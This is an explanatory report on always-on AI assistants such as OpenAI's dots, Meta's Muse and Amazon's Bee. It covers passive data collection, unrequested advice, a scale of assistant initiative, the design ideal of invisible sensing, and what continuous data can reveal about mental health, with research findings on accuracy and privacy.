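# Always-On Assistants: Unobtrusive Data Collection, Unrequested Advice, Privacy and Autonomy

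## What is an always-on assistant?

An always-on assistant is software that continuously collects data about a person and can offer advice or act without being asked. The data may come from email, calendars, bank accounts, a microphone worn on the wrist or a camera in a pair of glasses. Several of the largest technology companies released such assistants to the public in 2026, most of them running on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers in human-computer interaction had worked on the idea for decades before that, and philosophers have debated a more ambitious version that would tell people which choice fits their own moral values. Always-on assistants raise questions of privacy because they need a great deal of information about a person to be useful. They also raise questions of autonomy, which means governing one's own life by values and reasons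 one can accept as one's own, because they keep giving advice that the person didn't request.

*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI's announcement of 2 December 2026 about the assistants it calls dots, gives a small example. Someone buys a television, and a few weeks later the same set is on sale for $300 less. The dot detects the lower price, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the owner approves, starts a refund request. The owner had not asked about television prices and had probably stopped thinking about them. OpenAI is selling a product, so the example shows a dot working well, but it includes every part of how an always-on assistant works.

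### From data to advice

An always-on assistant works in a loop. It collects data, infers the person's situation and needs, decides whether to intervene, advises or acts if so, and learns from the person's response.

The dot in the example has to collect some record of the purchase, presumably a receipt in a mailbox that the owner has connected, and today's price. Software can get such information by checking at set times, or the other application can notify it when something changes. ChatGPT supports both. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe automations that start when an event occurs in a connected app, and an OpenAI help page gives the example of a conversation that receives new messages from a channel in Slack, a workplace chat service, that the user has asked ChatGPT to monitor. "Continuous" collection in these products therefore often means a steady supply of updates, though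 a wearable microphone comes closer to the literal sense.

All of this is passive data collection, which means gathering data from sensors, accounts or devices without the person entering anything. In this report, "passive" describes how the data reach the assistant, regardless of how they were created. *From Sight to Insight* (Dong, 2025), a talk by a Meta researcher who was not speaking for the company, uses the word differently. It sorts people's digital traces into active ones, such as emails, posts and questions, and passive ones, such as websites visited and music played. An email is active in that scheme because somebody wrote it, but an assistant that reads the inbox still collects it passively, because the writer enters nothing into the assistant and may have written the message years before the assistant existed.

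The next step is inference, which means drawing a conclusion about a person that the data don't directly record. A receipt records that somebody paid for a television on a certain date, but not that the buyer kept it, bought it for their own home, or would think $300 worth the trouble of a claim. These guesses are easy and mostly right, but others are harder. A transcript rarely contains an explicit statement of mood, yet Amazon's Bee wristband produces "mood insights" from recorded conversation, according to MacDailyNews' *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report.

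The assistant then has to decide whether to intervene. It could be right about the television and still do better to stay quiet, if the saving were three dollars or the owner were asleep. How a system should weigh the benefit of speaking against the disruption of interrupting is a research problem with its own literature. Older personalised software hardly needed this step. Dong describes an ideal personal assistant as one that observes, understands and provides, and gives the example of a social network, which observes what people read and post, works out what they enjoy, and provides more to read. Users of such a feed decide the timing themselves by opening the app when they want something, whereas an assistant that may speak at any hour has to choose when to speak.

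If it intervenes, it can advise, act, or do both. The dot in the example looks up the store's policy on its own, tells the owner what it found, and waits for approval before contacting the store.

Finally, an always-on assistant learns from its user. The Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post of 29 September 2026, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes dots as learning continuously from feedback and picking up a user's preferences, ways of thinking and standards of work. The response to each piece of advice becomes data for the next, so an approved refund is evidence that the owner welcomes this kind of help. This data is often poor, because the same swipe can dismiss a suggestion the user found wrong, right but badly timed, or right but none of the assistant's business.

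### Help on request and help without one

Reactive assistance is help that the system gives only after the user asks for it. Proactive assistance is help, advice or action that the system starts without a request at that moment. The qualifier "at that moment" matters because much of what companies sell as proactive begins with a request of some kind.

*OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) gives the example of a standing assignment. The user tells a dot to watch the internet bill, and at some later date the dot flags a price rise and looks for a better deal. In a sense the user asked for this, perhaps months earlier, but they could not have known which day the alert would come and may have forgotten the assignment altogether. Although the user chose the topic, the alert is proactive by the definition above because the system determined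 when to send it.

With the television, the system chose both. That is much further from ordinary delegation, and it seems to be what strikes people when they first try these products. In *Dots opens up*, Ortiz (2026), a reporter who had been sceptical of AI agents (software that carries out tasks as well as answering questions), recalls setting up a dot on a whim and giving it no instructions. The dot still began sending notifications about things it had flagged, and Ortiz was "honestly amazed" by them. One reporter's first impression is decent evidence that the help started without an assignment, but thin evidence that the help was good.

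An alarm clock is a borderline case at the other end of the definition. It technically counts as proactive because it goes off without a request at that moment, but the user chose both the subject and the time. Whether to include it matters little. The cases worth debating are those where the system chooses the time, and especially those where it chooses the subject.

### A scale of initiative

"Proactive" covers everything from a discreet alert to a completed purchase, so a finer scale is useful. At each step below, the system does a little more of the work that a person would otherwise do before anything happens.

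1. The assistant answers when asked. Anthropic (2026) offers a test feature called Personal Finance, which lets subscribers link bank, credit card, loan and investment accounts to its model Claude and then ask questions about their own money.
2. It notifies. The credit monitoring in ChatGPT can alert a user to a new inquiry, account or address on their credit report, as OpenAI's release notes explain. What to do about it is up to the user.
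3. It suggests. In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, a proposed next message may appear in the box where the user types. Pressing Tab accepts the wording, and even then nothing goes out until the user sends it.
4. It asks permission to act. A promotional image for Meta's assistant Muse, which appears in The Next Web's *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, includes the message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" The user's whole contribution is a yes or a no.
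5. It acts and reports. Dots can complete the next step in a piece of ongoing work while the user is away, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, and OpenAI describes them bringing results back for review.
6. It acts silently, and the user hears nothing before or after. An assistant that declined a meeting invitation and never mentioned it would be a strong case. A mild one is already routine: under one of the permission settings that OpenAI lists for ChatGPT, the software reads information in a connected app without asking.

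The last two steps are hard to tell apart in practice. Most actions of Grok Bot, an agent from Elon Musk's company xAI, "run on their own", according to the company's *Use Grok Bot*, while some bring up a card in the chat that the user must approve. Whether an action without a card counts as reported or silent depends on whether the user later sees a trace of it and understands what it means, so a log is a weak form of report if nobody opens it.

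The scale ranks single actions, and any one product will act at several levels in an afternoon. It measures only how much the system does by itself, not how much it influences the user. A suggestion that arrives while someone is undecided may change what they do far more than an assistant silently filing a dozen receipts, although the suggestion ranks lower on the scale.

### Collecting without advising, and the reverse

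How much data a system collects is independent of how much initiative it takes. A voice recorder that runs all day in a pocket collects a great deal of data but gives no advice, while a kitchen timer interrupts the cook without collecting any data about them.

The same separation shows up in the commercial products. Personal Finance in Claude can hold a view of someone's accounts that few of their friends will ever have, yet it sits on the bottom step of the scale, answering questions. The Halloween message sits three steps higher and could run on almost nothing: a calendar, plus a guess that the household dresses up. (Muse may well use more than that. The point is that it would not have to.)

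Restricting an always-on assistant's suggestions does little to restrict its data collection, or vice versa. A user who turns off annoying suggestions may still be recorded as much as before. One who cuts off the data may get just as many interruptions, but with less useful suggestions. An assistant that has learned to interrupt less can also seem less intrusive while it keeps accumulating data.

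The two tend to rise together, though, for a commercial reason. Unrequested help is mostly irritating unless it fits the person, and making it fit takes data. Bee, for example, began as something close to the recorder in the pocket, with summaries added. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* reports that its co-founder, Maria de Lourdes Zollo, plans to link the device to users' calendars and email accounts, so that it can draft messages and create meeting invitations from what people said aloud. This would give Bee both more initiative and more access to users' data. An always-on assistant in the full sense is high on both, which excludes the recorder and the timer.

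### What was in use at the end of 2026

Software that offers unrequested help is much older than language models. Microsoft's animated paperclip gave tips to people typing letters in Office 97, and recommendation feeds have long observed users and drawn inferences about them. In their first years, chatbots responded only when users wrote to them. According to an article on longform.social, OpenAI first moved away from this in September 2025 with ChatGPT Pulse, a morning briefing based on the user's recent chats, a connected Gmail inbox and Google Calendar, and direct feedback. Pulse was a preview for subscribers to the expensive Pro plan, and it delivered only a briefing. The assistants of 2026 can also contact users at other times of day and take actions for them.

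Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) described it as more proactive and longer-running than a typical chatbot, though it looks like a text thread. People talk to it in its own app or in WhatsApp. It launched in the United States, free for most uses. Muse runs on a virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud that holds the agent and the person's data.

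Muse draws on the apps that its user chooses to connect. For email, the user also chooses whether Muse can only read messages or also send them. It keeps a memory of past conversations, and Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) states that this memory lets it make suggestions unprompted and act on details "that person only mentioned once". In Meta's example of a dinner party, Muse turns a recipe video that the user saved on Instagram into a grocery list, suggests a menu, and recalls the friends' dietary restrictions before it sends the invitations, so its memory also holds information about the friends. For longer tasks, it keeps working after the user closes the app and comes back when something changes or when it needs approval, for instance before a purchase. Meta claims that Muse gets people better results with less effort, such as a higher price for a used car or a lower bill, but the announcement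 includes no measurements to support this.

A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had imagined a more intimate agent in an essay that Fortune (2026) reported on. It would monitor its owner's sleep, watch them train and give feedback, plan recipes for weekend baking with a daughter, order the ingredients and make suggestions while the two of them bake. Muse as launched does much less. Meta's announcement mentions adjusting a training plan, but not monitoring sleep or watching anyone exercise. Watching exercise would require a device with a camera, and Meta says Muse is "coming soon" to its AI glasses.

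OpenAI followed with dots on 29 September. A dot works on a separate computer in the cloud, with a web browser, and plugins can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Keverenge reported at the launch that a user can reach the same dot through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new Dots feature launches in the UK and EU today* advises that dots work best once they can see the user's email and calendar. At first, individuals could use dots only on the Pro plan, and not in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz that the feature needs a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company learn how people use it. On 2 December OpenAI extended dots to the cheaper Plus plan worldwide and to the European countries it had left out. Ortiz attributes the European delay to the time regulators took.

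Besides the television refund, OpenAI's examples of what dots do unasked include catching an unexpected increase in an internet bill, and spotting a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event the user is organising, then helping to rearrange the shifts. OpenAI describes everything on its list as help "before you ask", but some items, such as watching for apartments within a budget, are closer to errands that a person would assign. Since late October, some American subscribers have also been able to let their dot text them. It sends updates without being prompted, and OpenAI states that it has no access to the user's other messages. This small feature greatly changes how the assistant reaches people, since its texts arrive among messages from friends and family, whether or not the user opens ChatGPT. OpenAI also plans to give dots their own email addresses and have them sit in on meetings, where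 they would take notes, answer questions privately and start follow-ups.

The UK launch came with commercial partners. TechRadar names the supermarket Tesco, the price-comparison site MoneySuperMarket and several other retailers and booking services, and presents the partnerships as a way to make jobs like checking for a cheaper energy deal run smoothly. They probably do, but they also mean that some of the companies a dot may deal with on a user's behalf have an agreement with the dot's maker.

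Anthropic opened a research preview of Claude Duet on 21 October for subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. Its release notes describe Duet as a new app in which Claude works as a proactive agent, but do not list the accounts it connects to or the kinds of task it starts. Duet is easy to confuse with Claude Tag, an Anthropic product for workplaces. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Tag, an always-on AI teammate* describes an assistant that works in a company's Slack, follows the conversations there, and joins in unprompted to flag updates and tasks. Tag collects data from a whole group because it draws on what colleagues write to one another.

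Wearables collect data from the physical world rather than from connected accounts. Bee, which costs $50 and has no screen, is worn on the wrist or clipped to clothing. It records and transcribes conversations through the day and turns them into recaps, to-do lists and the mood insights already mentioned. When T3 wrote about Bee, a feature for drafting emails and invitations was still to come. Amazon says that only customers can see their transcripts and summaries unless they choose to share them, and that it aims for an AI that "understands you" and fits into every part of life. At the CES trade show in January 2026, Amazon (2026) grouped Bee with other products meant to "disappear into the background", including its home-security cameras and Alexa+, a voice assistant that can bring up information before anyone asks for it.

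Smart glasses would add video to audio, and they are the least settled of these devices. *Sensible Agent*, a 2025 Google Research project, described glasses that would guide a wearer through an unfamiliar station or discreetly offer a suggestion in a crowd. It noted that agents at the time still depended mostly on spoken commands, which are awkward in company and sometimes impractical. Because they depended on commands, these agents were reactive, even though they could see the wearer's surroundings.

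## Why make data collection unnoticeable?

Amazon's wish for devices that "disappear into the background" is old in computing, and it is ambiguous. Data collection can be effortless (it takes no work from the person it concerns), unobtrusive (it draws none of their attention) or covert (they don't know about it). People call all three "invisible", so a good argument for saving someone work or attention can be mistaken for an argument for collecting data without their knowledge.

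A sleep sensor illustrates the difference between effortless, unobtrusive and covert data collection. Someone buys a thin pad that registers movement and breathing, slides it under their mattress and connects it to their assistant. The pad is then effortless, because they only have to go to bed, and unobtrusive, because they can't feel it. It isn't covert, because they put it there themselves. A cuff that inflated around the arm every half hour to take blood pressure would be just as effortless, but it would be obtrusive because they would feel it. If the owner lends the bedroom to a friend without mentioning the pad, it is covert for the friend but not for the owner.

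Over time, data collection may become covert for the owner too. *Surveillance On/Off*, an interview study of people with home surveillance systems, opens with a 64-year-old woman who was sitting on the sofa talking with company when they remembered the camera pointing at them. They couldn't tell whether it was filming them at that moment or only filmed when an alarm went off. Although she still knew she owned a camera, she didn't know when it was recording, which is most of what she would need to know to adjust her behavior.

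Könings, Schaub and Weber (2013), in *Who, How, and Why?*, make the more general point that people who use systems built to support them invisibly often don't know what the systems can gather, or even that they are there. This can happen without anyone hiding anything. London, Razin and colleagues, in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, warn that forgetting about an unintrusive system may put consent at risk as well as privacy, since people may no longer have in mind what they agreed to.

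### Less work

Keeping a record by hand is a chore, and people give up chores. A sleep diary needs an entry every morning for as long as the assistant is to have any information about its owner's nights, and a food diary needs several a day. Much smaller jobs slip people's minds. The researchers behind *Smart Webcam Cover* surveyed 200 people about the covers they put over their laptop cameras, and 61.5% occasionally forgot to put the cover back after using the camera. That job takes about a second, and they had chosen to take it on. (The researchers' remedy was a film that covers the lens by default, so saving people work can protect their privacy as well as erode it.)

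Missing entries also distort what the assistant infers from the rest. They probably don't go missing at random, so a longer record may not make up for them. Someone who keeps a sleep diary for two good weeks and drops it in the third may well have dropped it because the third week was bad, which leaves out the nights most useful for detecting low mood. A pad under the mattress keeps recording through the bad week. It will have gaps too, when the owner travels or a cable comes loose, but those have less to do with how the owner feels.

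London and colleagues discuss older adults with mild cognitive impairment, who could use a voice assistant for reminders. With a reactive assistant, they have to foresee what they will forget, decide when a reminder would help, and set it up, which takes the same abilities whose decline made them want an assistant. Passive data collection, combined with unrequested help, could take over much of that planning. This seems to be the best argument for effortless collection, but people with failing memories are presumably also the most likely to forget that the sensors are there.

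These are all reasons to remove the work of collecting data, not to make the collection unnoticeable. A pad that beeped each evening when it started recording would produce just as complete a record.

Talk of "friction" blurs the difference between sparing users work and keeping them uninformed. According to *Your future AI Assistant still needs to earn your trust*, an analysis by the campaign group Privacy International, the friction that developers are tempted to remove consists of the user's consent, involvement and knowledge. Involvement is work, and most people would be glad of less of it, but it doesn't follow that they want to know less. Microsoft's Recall, Privacy International's case study, shows that a company can reduce users' involvement without reducing their knowledge. Recall takes a picture of a computer's screen every few seconds so that the owner can later search for anything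 they have seen. Microsoft announced it in May 2024, met a backlash over privacy and security, and relaunched it switched off by default, with clearer signs of when it was running. For people who turn it on, the capture is as effortless as before. Recall also records video and chat from conference calls, so it may well be covert for the other people on the call.

### Less attention

Mark Weiser made the classic case for sparing people's attention in *The Computer for the 21st Century*, a 1991 article in Scientific American. He worked at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, where he coined the term "ubiquitous computing" for a future in which small computers in everyday objects replace the PC. He started from the psychological fact that people stop being aware of something once they have learned it well. A practised reader takes in a street sign without noticing that they are reading, and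 so can think about where to go. Computers in 1991 still required attention, and nobody could attend to the hundreds that Weiser was planning for every room. He compared them to the 22 electric motors listed in the shop manual of a typical car. A careful driver might be able to tell when each one was running, but would have no reason to.

The argument is sound for motors and street signs, which gather no information about the people who ignore them. But some of the machines in Weiser's laboratory did gather such information. Staff wore badges that broadcast their identity to receivers around the building, and appointment diaries then "wrote themselves". Several people spending time in one room counted as a meeting, and its subject was probably whatever files were open on the room's screen. This was passive data collection combined with inference, decades before language models. Weiser warned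 that the same information could do real harm in the hands of bosses, officials or marketing firms, and that one rogue device could record everything that happened in a room.

His remedy was encryption, which can stop outsiders from reading the data but doesn't help anyone in the room find out that a device is recording. He also sometimes blurred the difference between not paying attention to a computer and not knowing it is there. He expected most of these computers to be "invisible in fact as well as in metaphor", and remarked that it might be impossible even to find all the computers in a room. People's limited attention is a reason to let them ignore machines, but not to stop them from finding the machines when they want to.

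In *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, Weiser and Brown (1996) use "periphery" for whatever people are attuned to without attending to it. A driver doesn't listen to the engine, but notices an odd noise at once. Weiser and Brown call technology calm if it moves easily between the periphery and the centre of attention. People can then keep track of more things than they could attend to at once, and take control of something that seems wrong by bringing it to the centre. The person, not the surroundings, has to control that movement.

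One of their examples is the Dangling String, by the artist Natalie Jeremijenko. Eight feet of plastic string hang from a small motor in a hallway ceiling. The motor is wired to a nearby network cable and twitches with every passing bit of data, so the string barely moves when the network is quiet and whirls noisily when it is busy. People notice the string at first because it is odd. It then fades into the background, where people in the surrounding offices can still see and hear it.

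Calm technology, at least in this example, makes a hidden flow of data perceptible. A mattress pad that nobody can see, hear or feel isn't in the periphery, because its owner can't sense when something about it changes. A calm version might have a small lamp that changed colour when the pad began sending data somewhere new. The owner could ignore the lamp for years and still have it when it mattered. Weiser and Brown therefore give equally strong reasons to remove demands on attention and to keep information available.

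### Behaviour under observation

People also behave differently when they know that someone is measuring them, an effect social scientists call reactivity. In *Unobtrusive Measures* (1966), a book about reactivity, Eugene Webb and colleagues urged researchers to look for evidence that doesn't depend on a subject's cooperation. If the aim is to learn how people really live, reactivity looks like a reason to hide the instruments.

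Two long studies show what reactivity is like at home. For *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (2012), Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues put video cameras with microphones into ten volunteer households in Finland. They also logged the use of computers, the wireless network, smartphones, televisions, DVDs and customer cards, and reported on the first six months. *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012), an Aalto University press release, gives more results. The twelve participants filled in a monthly stress questionnaire and gave interviews at six and twelve months. The system caused all but one of them annoyance, concern, anxiety or even anger, although a standardised scale showed no harm as severe as depression or alcoholism. One household left at six months because the loss of privacy had become unbearable. The researchers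 were surprised that computer logging disturbed people as much as the cameras did.

Almost all the participants changed their behaviour to control what the system recorded. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others did them outside the home. After about three months their reactions levelled off, which the researchers attributed to these new habits making the intrusion tolerable. Oulasvirta explained that the habits were fragile because any unexpected social event could disrupt them. Oulasvirta and colleagues conclude that people can grow accustomed to surveillance even if they oppose it, but here that meant something like learning to protect themselves from it. This is a problem for a designer who wants complete data, because complaints may stop at about the time that the most private parts of life disappear from the record.

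In a more recent study, people gradually stopped guarding their behaviour against sensors. Between 2018 and 2022, Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) followed four pairs of students, each of whom spent an academic year in a flat with more than 70 sensors for movement, interaction and energy use. The students paid no rent or bills, and gave 48 interviews in all. At first they tried to make their behaviour look good. One left parts of the flat unheated despite feeling cold. Another, called Flo in the paper, swept and washed up because it would look bad not to, and during a Covid lockdown went home to the family's village for a week to get away from the sensors. That was in December 2020, and by February Flo was tired of acting like a perfect human being and had stopped. A student in the last pair said in May that they had completely forgotten the cameras, which were now part of the decor.

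Roques and colleagues describe a common sequence in which the students protected themselves, found it exhausting, persuaded themselves that the data didn't matter much, and eventually stopped noticing. By then they had forgotten the need for protection, so going unprotected was no longer a choice. Unobtrusive collection had become covert, even for people who had every opportunity to know better. The study may overstate how easily this happens. Its eight participants described their own behaviour, and the researchers had turned away applicants who scored high on neuroticism, the trait most closely tied to stress and anxiety. The Finnish volunteers answered an internet advertisement, so they too were probably more relaxed about recording than most people.

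Reactivity is the only reason for invisibility that could support keeping people from knowing about the sensors. The students reacted to that knowledge, so smaller or better-hidden sensors would have changed little if the students had still been told about them. Even so, the case for secrecy is weak. In the French flat, much of the reactivity faded after a few months, although the residents were fully informed. An assistant also has a different purpose from a scientific study. A researcher may want to know how someone sleeps when nobody is measuring, but the owner of a mattress pad sleeps on it every night. If the pad makes them go to bed earlier, the assistant should record those earlier nights, which are possibly what the owner paid for. Secrecy would be more useful where people have a motive to look better than they are, as they might with the software some philosophers have proposed for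 monitoring whether someone is fit to make a moral decision.

### Notice and seams

*Privacy by Design* (Langheinrich, 2001), published ten years after Weiser's article, argues that invisibility is one of four features that make ubiquitous computing a special threat to privacy. The others are that the computers are everywhere, that their sensors might eventually detect even stress or fear, and that they can store a searchable record of a person's whole life. The paper then derives six principles for designers from the "fair information practices" behind most privacy law: notice, choice and consent, anonymity and pseudonymity, proximity and locality, adequate security, and access and recourse. The most fundamental is notice, which means that no system should collect data about an identifiable person without that person being able to know of it.

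One of Langheinrich's examples is a coffee cup that records conversations to aid its owner's memory. The owner accidentally leaves it in a colleague's office, and that evening she discovers that the colleague spent most of the day gossiping about her. The effortless, unobtrusive device became covert simply because its owner walked away. The principle of proximity would prevent this accident by having the cup record only when its owner is present, so that it keeps nothing she couldn't have heard herself.

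Notice doesn't have to take much attention. Langheinrich suggests that buildings and devices broadcast a machine-readable statement of the types of data they collect. Software on a person's own device could then check the statement against preferences they had set beforehand, as some web browsers were starting to do with sites' privacy policies. One announcement at a building's front door could cover every microphone inside. Langheinrich rejects asking each time, because pressing OK for hundreds of devices on a busy street would exhaust anyone's patience. But Langheinrich also asks whether someone has really consented if a software agent handled the matter in the background. The same doubt applies to notice, since a person who never looks at the announcements their phone processes is no better informed than before.

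In *Seamful and Seamless Design in Ubiquitous Computing*, Chalmers and MacColl object that engineers turned Weiser's ideal of the invisible tool into a demand for "seamless" systems, whose joins and limits the user never sees. Weiser called seamlessness misguided and asked for "beautiful seams". Seamful design leaves some of a system's workings visible so that people can use them. For example, mobile phones show signal bars, which help callers decide where to stand, but hide the handover from one cell to the next unless the owner sets the phone to display it.

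Chalmers and MacColl saw a hidden seam cause problems in their own system at an exhibition in Glasgow, where a map didn't show the error in its location sensors. A visitor carrying a handheld computer toured the rooms with two people who were visiting online, and the map showed all three as precise points. The ultrasonic sensors that located the handheld computer were accurate to about half a metre half of the time, and to 1.83 metres 95% of the time. As a result, the visitor's point sometimes jumped by up to two metres, which made it harder for the others to tell what the visitor was looking at, and the group had to clear up some of the confusion by talking. They concluded that a blurred area might have been more useful than the point.

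An assistant's guess about its owner's mood is much less certain than an estimate of position in a room, and a confident label such as "low" also hides that uncertainty. If the assistant showed alongside the label that it had no sleep data for Tuesday and had relied on two short conversations, the owner could discount the guess. Showing gaps in the data partly answers the worry about them, because a gap does less damage when the owner can see it than when the software has quietly filled it in. Gaps are also socially useful. Chalmers and MacColl mention that patchy reception gives people a credible excuse for not returning a call, and someone with a complete record of their day would have fewer such excuses.

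This objection doesn't require devices to display everything they do. Chalmers and MacColl say explicitly that seams aren't always good, and Petersen, in *Remarkable Computing*, argues only that the ideal of unremarkable technology is too narrow for the home. Few people want to study their mattress pad at night, but the objection applies if they can't inspect how it works during the day either.

### Do people notice recording lights?

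A small light that comes on with the camera is the usual way to try to keep people informed without bothering them. *Somebody's Watching Me?* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether it works on laptops, where criminals had secretly recorded people to extort them. Among participants doing a task on the computer, 45% noticed that the webcam light was on, compared with 5% when the task was on paper in front of the same computer. When the researchers added symbols on the screen, the figures rose to 93% and 59%. The new indicator worked better because it was more obtrusive, so designers who want both an unobtrusive system and an informed public have to give up some of one for the other.

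Smart glasses make this harder because the people in front of them have no screen to look at. Worldwide shipments of smart glasses without displays grew by 210% from 2023 to 2024 and more than doubled again in 2025, according to market figures in *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026). Meta plans to bring Muse to its glasses, which would connect some of these devices' cameras to an always-on assistant.

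*Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), a study of YouTube videos by people who use AR glasses, reports several complaints about the recording light on Meta's Ray-Ban model. The light was hard to notice during the day, though easier at night. Many bystanders (people recorded by someone else's device) didn't know what it was for, since it didn't blink red as people expect a recording light to do. One user found that covering the light didn't stop the camera. Another liked "how sneaky they are", because their fiancée, who disliked having her picture taken with a phone, didn't notice the glasses. Since people chose to post these videos, they can't show how often bystanders miss the light, but they do show that some wearers like it being easy to miss.

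A brighter light would solve only part of the problem. The questionnaire for *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of wearers and bystanders, had separate options for saying that the light is too small and that the bystander doesn't know what it means. *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025) cites earlier findings that status lights are often too subtle and that sleek frames hide the camera. Some researchers have built systems that let bystanders declare whether they are willing to appear in a recording, but the same paper points out that these help only people who already realise there might be a camera.

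## What does continuous data collection reveal, and about whom?

The owner of an always-on assistant can know exactly which sensors are running without knowing what the data reveal. A bedtime, a bus journey or a grocery order reveals very little by itself, and most people would tell a stranger about any of them. Software can infer more by combining these records, because far fewer explanations fit all of them than fit any one.

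### From ordinary records to a diagnosis

Suppose an assistant has access to its owner's sleep-tracking mattress pad, location, keyboard and bank account. Over one fortnight, the owner falls asleep after 3 a.m. most nights, leaves home on four days instead of the usual eleven, types more slowly, and orders late-night takeaways instead of doing the weekly grocery shop. None of these changes is very private, but together they suggest depression, which the owner may not have mentioned to anyone.

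As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that one person in 20 is depressed in a given fortnight, and that each of the four changes is three times as likely in someone who is. One change then raises the probability of depression from 5% to 14%. If the changes are otherwise unrelated, their effects multiply, and all four together raise it to 81%. But the changes often are related. A new baby or a run of night shifts could cause all four, in which case the later changes add little evidence to the first. Software that multiplied the effects anyway would assign a high probability of depression to many new parents who aren't depressed.

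Researchers already use signals like these, apart from the purchases. *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress*, a 2025 review, describes work that linked mild depressive symptoms to a mix of phone data, including location, keyboard activity, call logs and when people unlocked their phones.

*OAK-Mind* (Ji, Jiang et al., 2026) presents a system that makes this kind of inference in steps that a person can read. Someone first answers a short questionnaire, rating from 0 to 3 how often they have felt down and how often they have had little interest in things over the past two weeks. Their phone and fitness tracker then collect data. At least 50 days later, the system prompts a language model separately about sleep, physical activity, movement between places, and phone use. Each prompt includes a summary of research on that behaviour and depression, and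 instructs the model to compare the latest two weeks with the two weeks before the questionnaire. Another prompt has the model combine its four answers, and a final one has it estimate whether the person's questionnaire scores have "improved", been "stable" or "worsened", and give a reason.

For one student, the model identified fewer nights with very little sleep, steps every day, trips to several places, more frequent phone unlocks and more outgoing calls. It inferred that the student's depression had probably eased, although the data included no direct record of mood.

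However, the model treated gaps in the data as evidence about the student's sleep. Many nights were missing from the first two weeks, which the model took to suggest "an inconsistent sleep pattern rather than a stable routine". It later counted the more complete records as part of the improvement. A tracker with a flat battery would have produced the same gaps. This is a different danger from software quietly filling in missing data. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the model's explanations describe the data accurately.

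### How accurate are inferences about mental health?

Published accuracy figures vary widely, mostly because researchers test their models differently. *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 16 studies with 1,189 patients. The software correctly identified 89% of people with depression and 93% of people without it. Even these rates would produce many false alarms in everyday use. If one in five wearers is depressed, about 76% of the people flagged have depression. If one in 20 is, the figure drops to 40%.

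The true rates are probably worse. Eleven of the 16 studies used the same public dataset, and most of these had only 55 participants, 23 of them depressed. Researchers also tested each model on data from the same source they had used to develop it. The results for predicting depressive episodes were weaker and came from only two studies. The software wrongly flagged 35% of cases with no episode. At that rate, an assistant that checked every week would give a person who stayed well about 18 false alarms a year.

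For an always-on assistant, the more relevant test is whether a model still works on new people or in a later year. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) collected phone and Fitbit data for *GLOBEM Dataset* from 497 students at an American university, for ten weeks each spring from 2018 to 2021. They then ran 18 algorithms for detecting at least mild symptoms. They scored each algorithm by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of symptomatic cases it detected and the share of other cases it correctly ruled out, so guessing scores 50%.

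When Xu and colleagues trained algorithms on the earlier part of each student's data and tested them on the later part, the best score was 69%. When they trained on three of the years and tested on the fourth, the best score was 55%, and the algorithm that had scored 69% fell to 50%, no better than chance. The pandemic explains some of this, since the students' daily steps dropped by nearly half. But the best score was still only 57% when they restricted the test to students who had taken part in more than one year. *PULSE* (2026), a project on support for cancer survivors, still describes the problem as a persistent challenge.

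Ji and colleagues' system needs no training on other people's data, so this problem should affect it less. Among 124 students from the same dataset, it correctly identified the direction of change in depression for 56%, compared with the 45% it would have got right by always answering "stable". On a second dataset, with 40 students, the figures were 52% and 40%. For anxiety in the larger group, they were 45% and 42%. The depression results are a real improvement on always answering "stable", which would never detect a change, but the system was still wrong about more than two in five students. It used GPT-5.4, and a stronger model might or might not do better. It also needed complete fortnights of data and an initial questionnaire, which an assistant that asked its owner nothing would not have.

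### What words and video give away

What people say usually reveals more about them than their step counts do. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) tested a language model on 240 synthetic conversations. The model extracted an average of nine personal attributes from each, and its first guess was correct for 76.5% of them, or about seven of the nine. It was more accurate on demographic attributes such as age and marital status (80.4%) than on mental health (74.6%), because speakers tend to state demographic details outright. Some of the task was therefore closer to reading than to inference, and real conversations may be messier than synthetic ones.

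The wrong guesses follow patterns. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (2026), a language model estimated people's income from their Google searches. It associated premium services and business software with high earners, and budget shopping and exam registrations with low earners. It was often right, but it regularly judged students and people on low incomes to be rich if they had looked up expensive goods or professional certificates. An always-on assistant also picks up what people are curious about, so it could easily make the same mistake and suggest hotels they can't afford.

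First-person video can also reveal personal details about the wearer, whose hands are usually in shot even though their face isn't. In *EgoPrivacy*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on thousands of clips from more than 800 people. Without any special training, the best models identified the wearer's gender in 73% of clips, race in 65% and age group in 80%. Always giving the most common answer would have scored 61%, 54% and 79%, which is a fairer baseline than the random guessing that Li and colleagues emphasise. The models therefore picked up some information about gender and race, but almost none about age. On a second set of videos, filmed at home by 112 other people, the best result for age was 57%.

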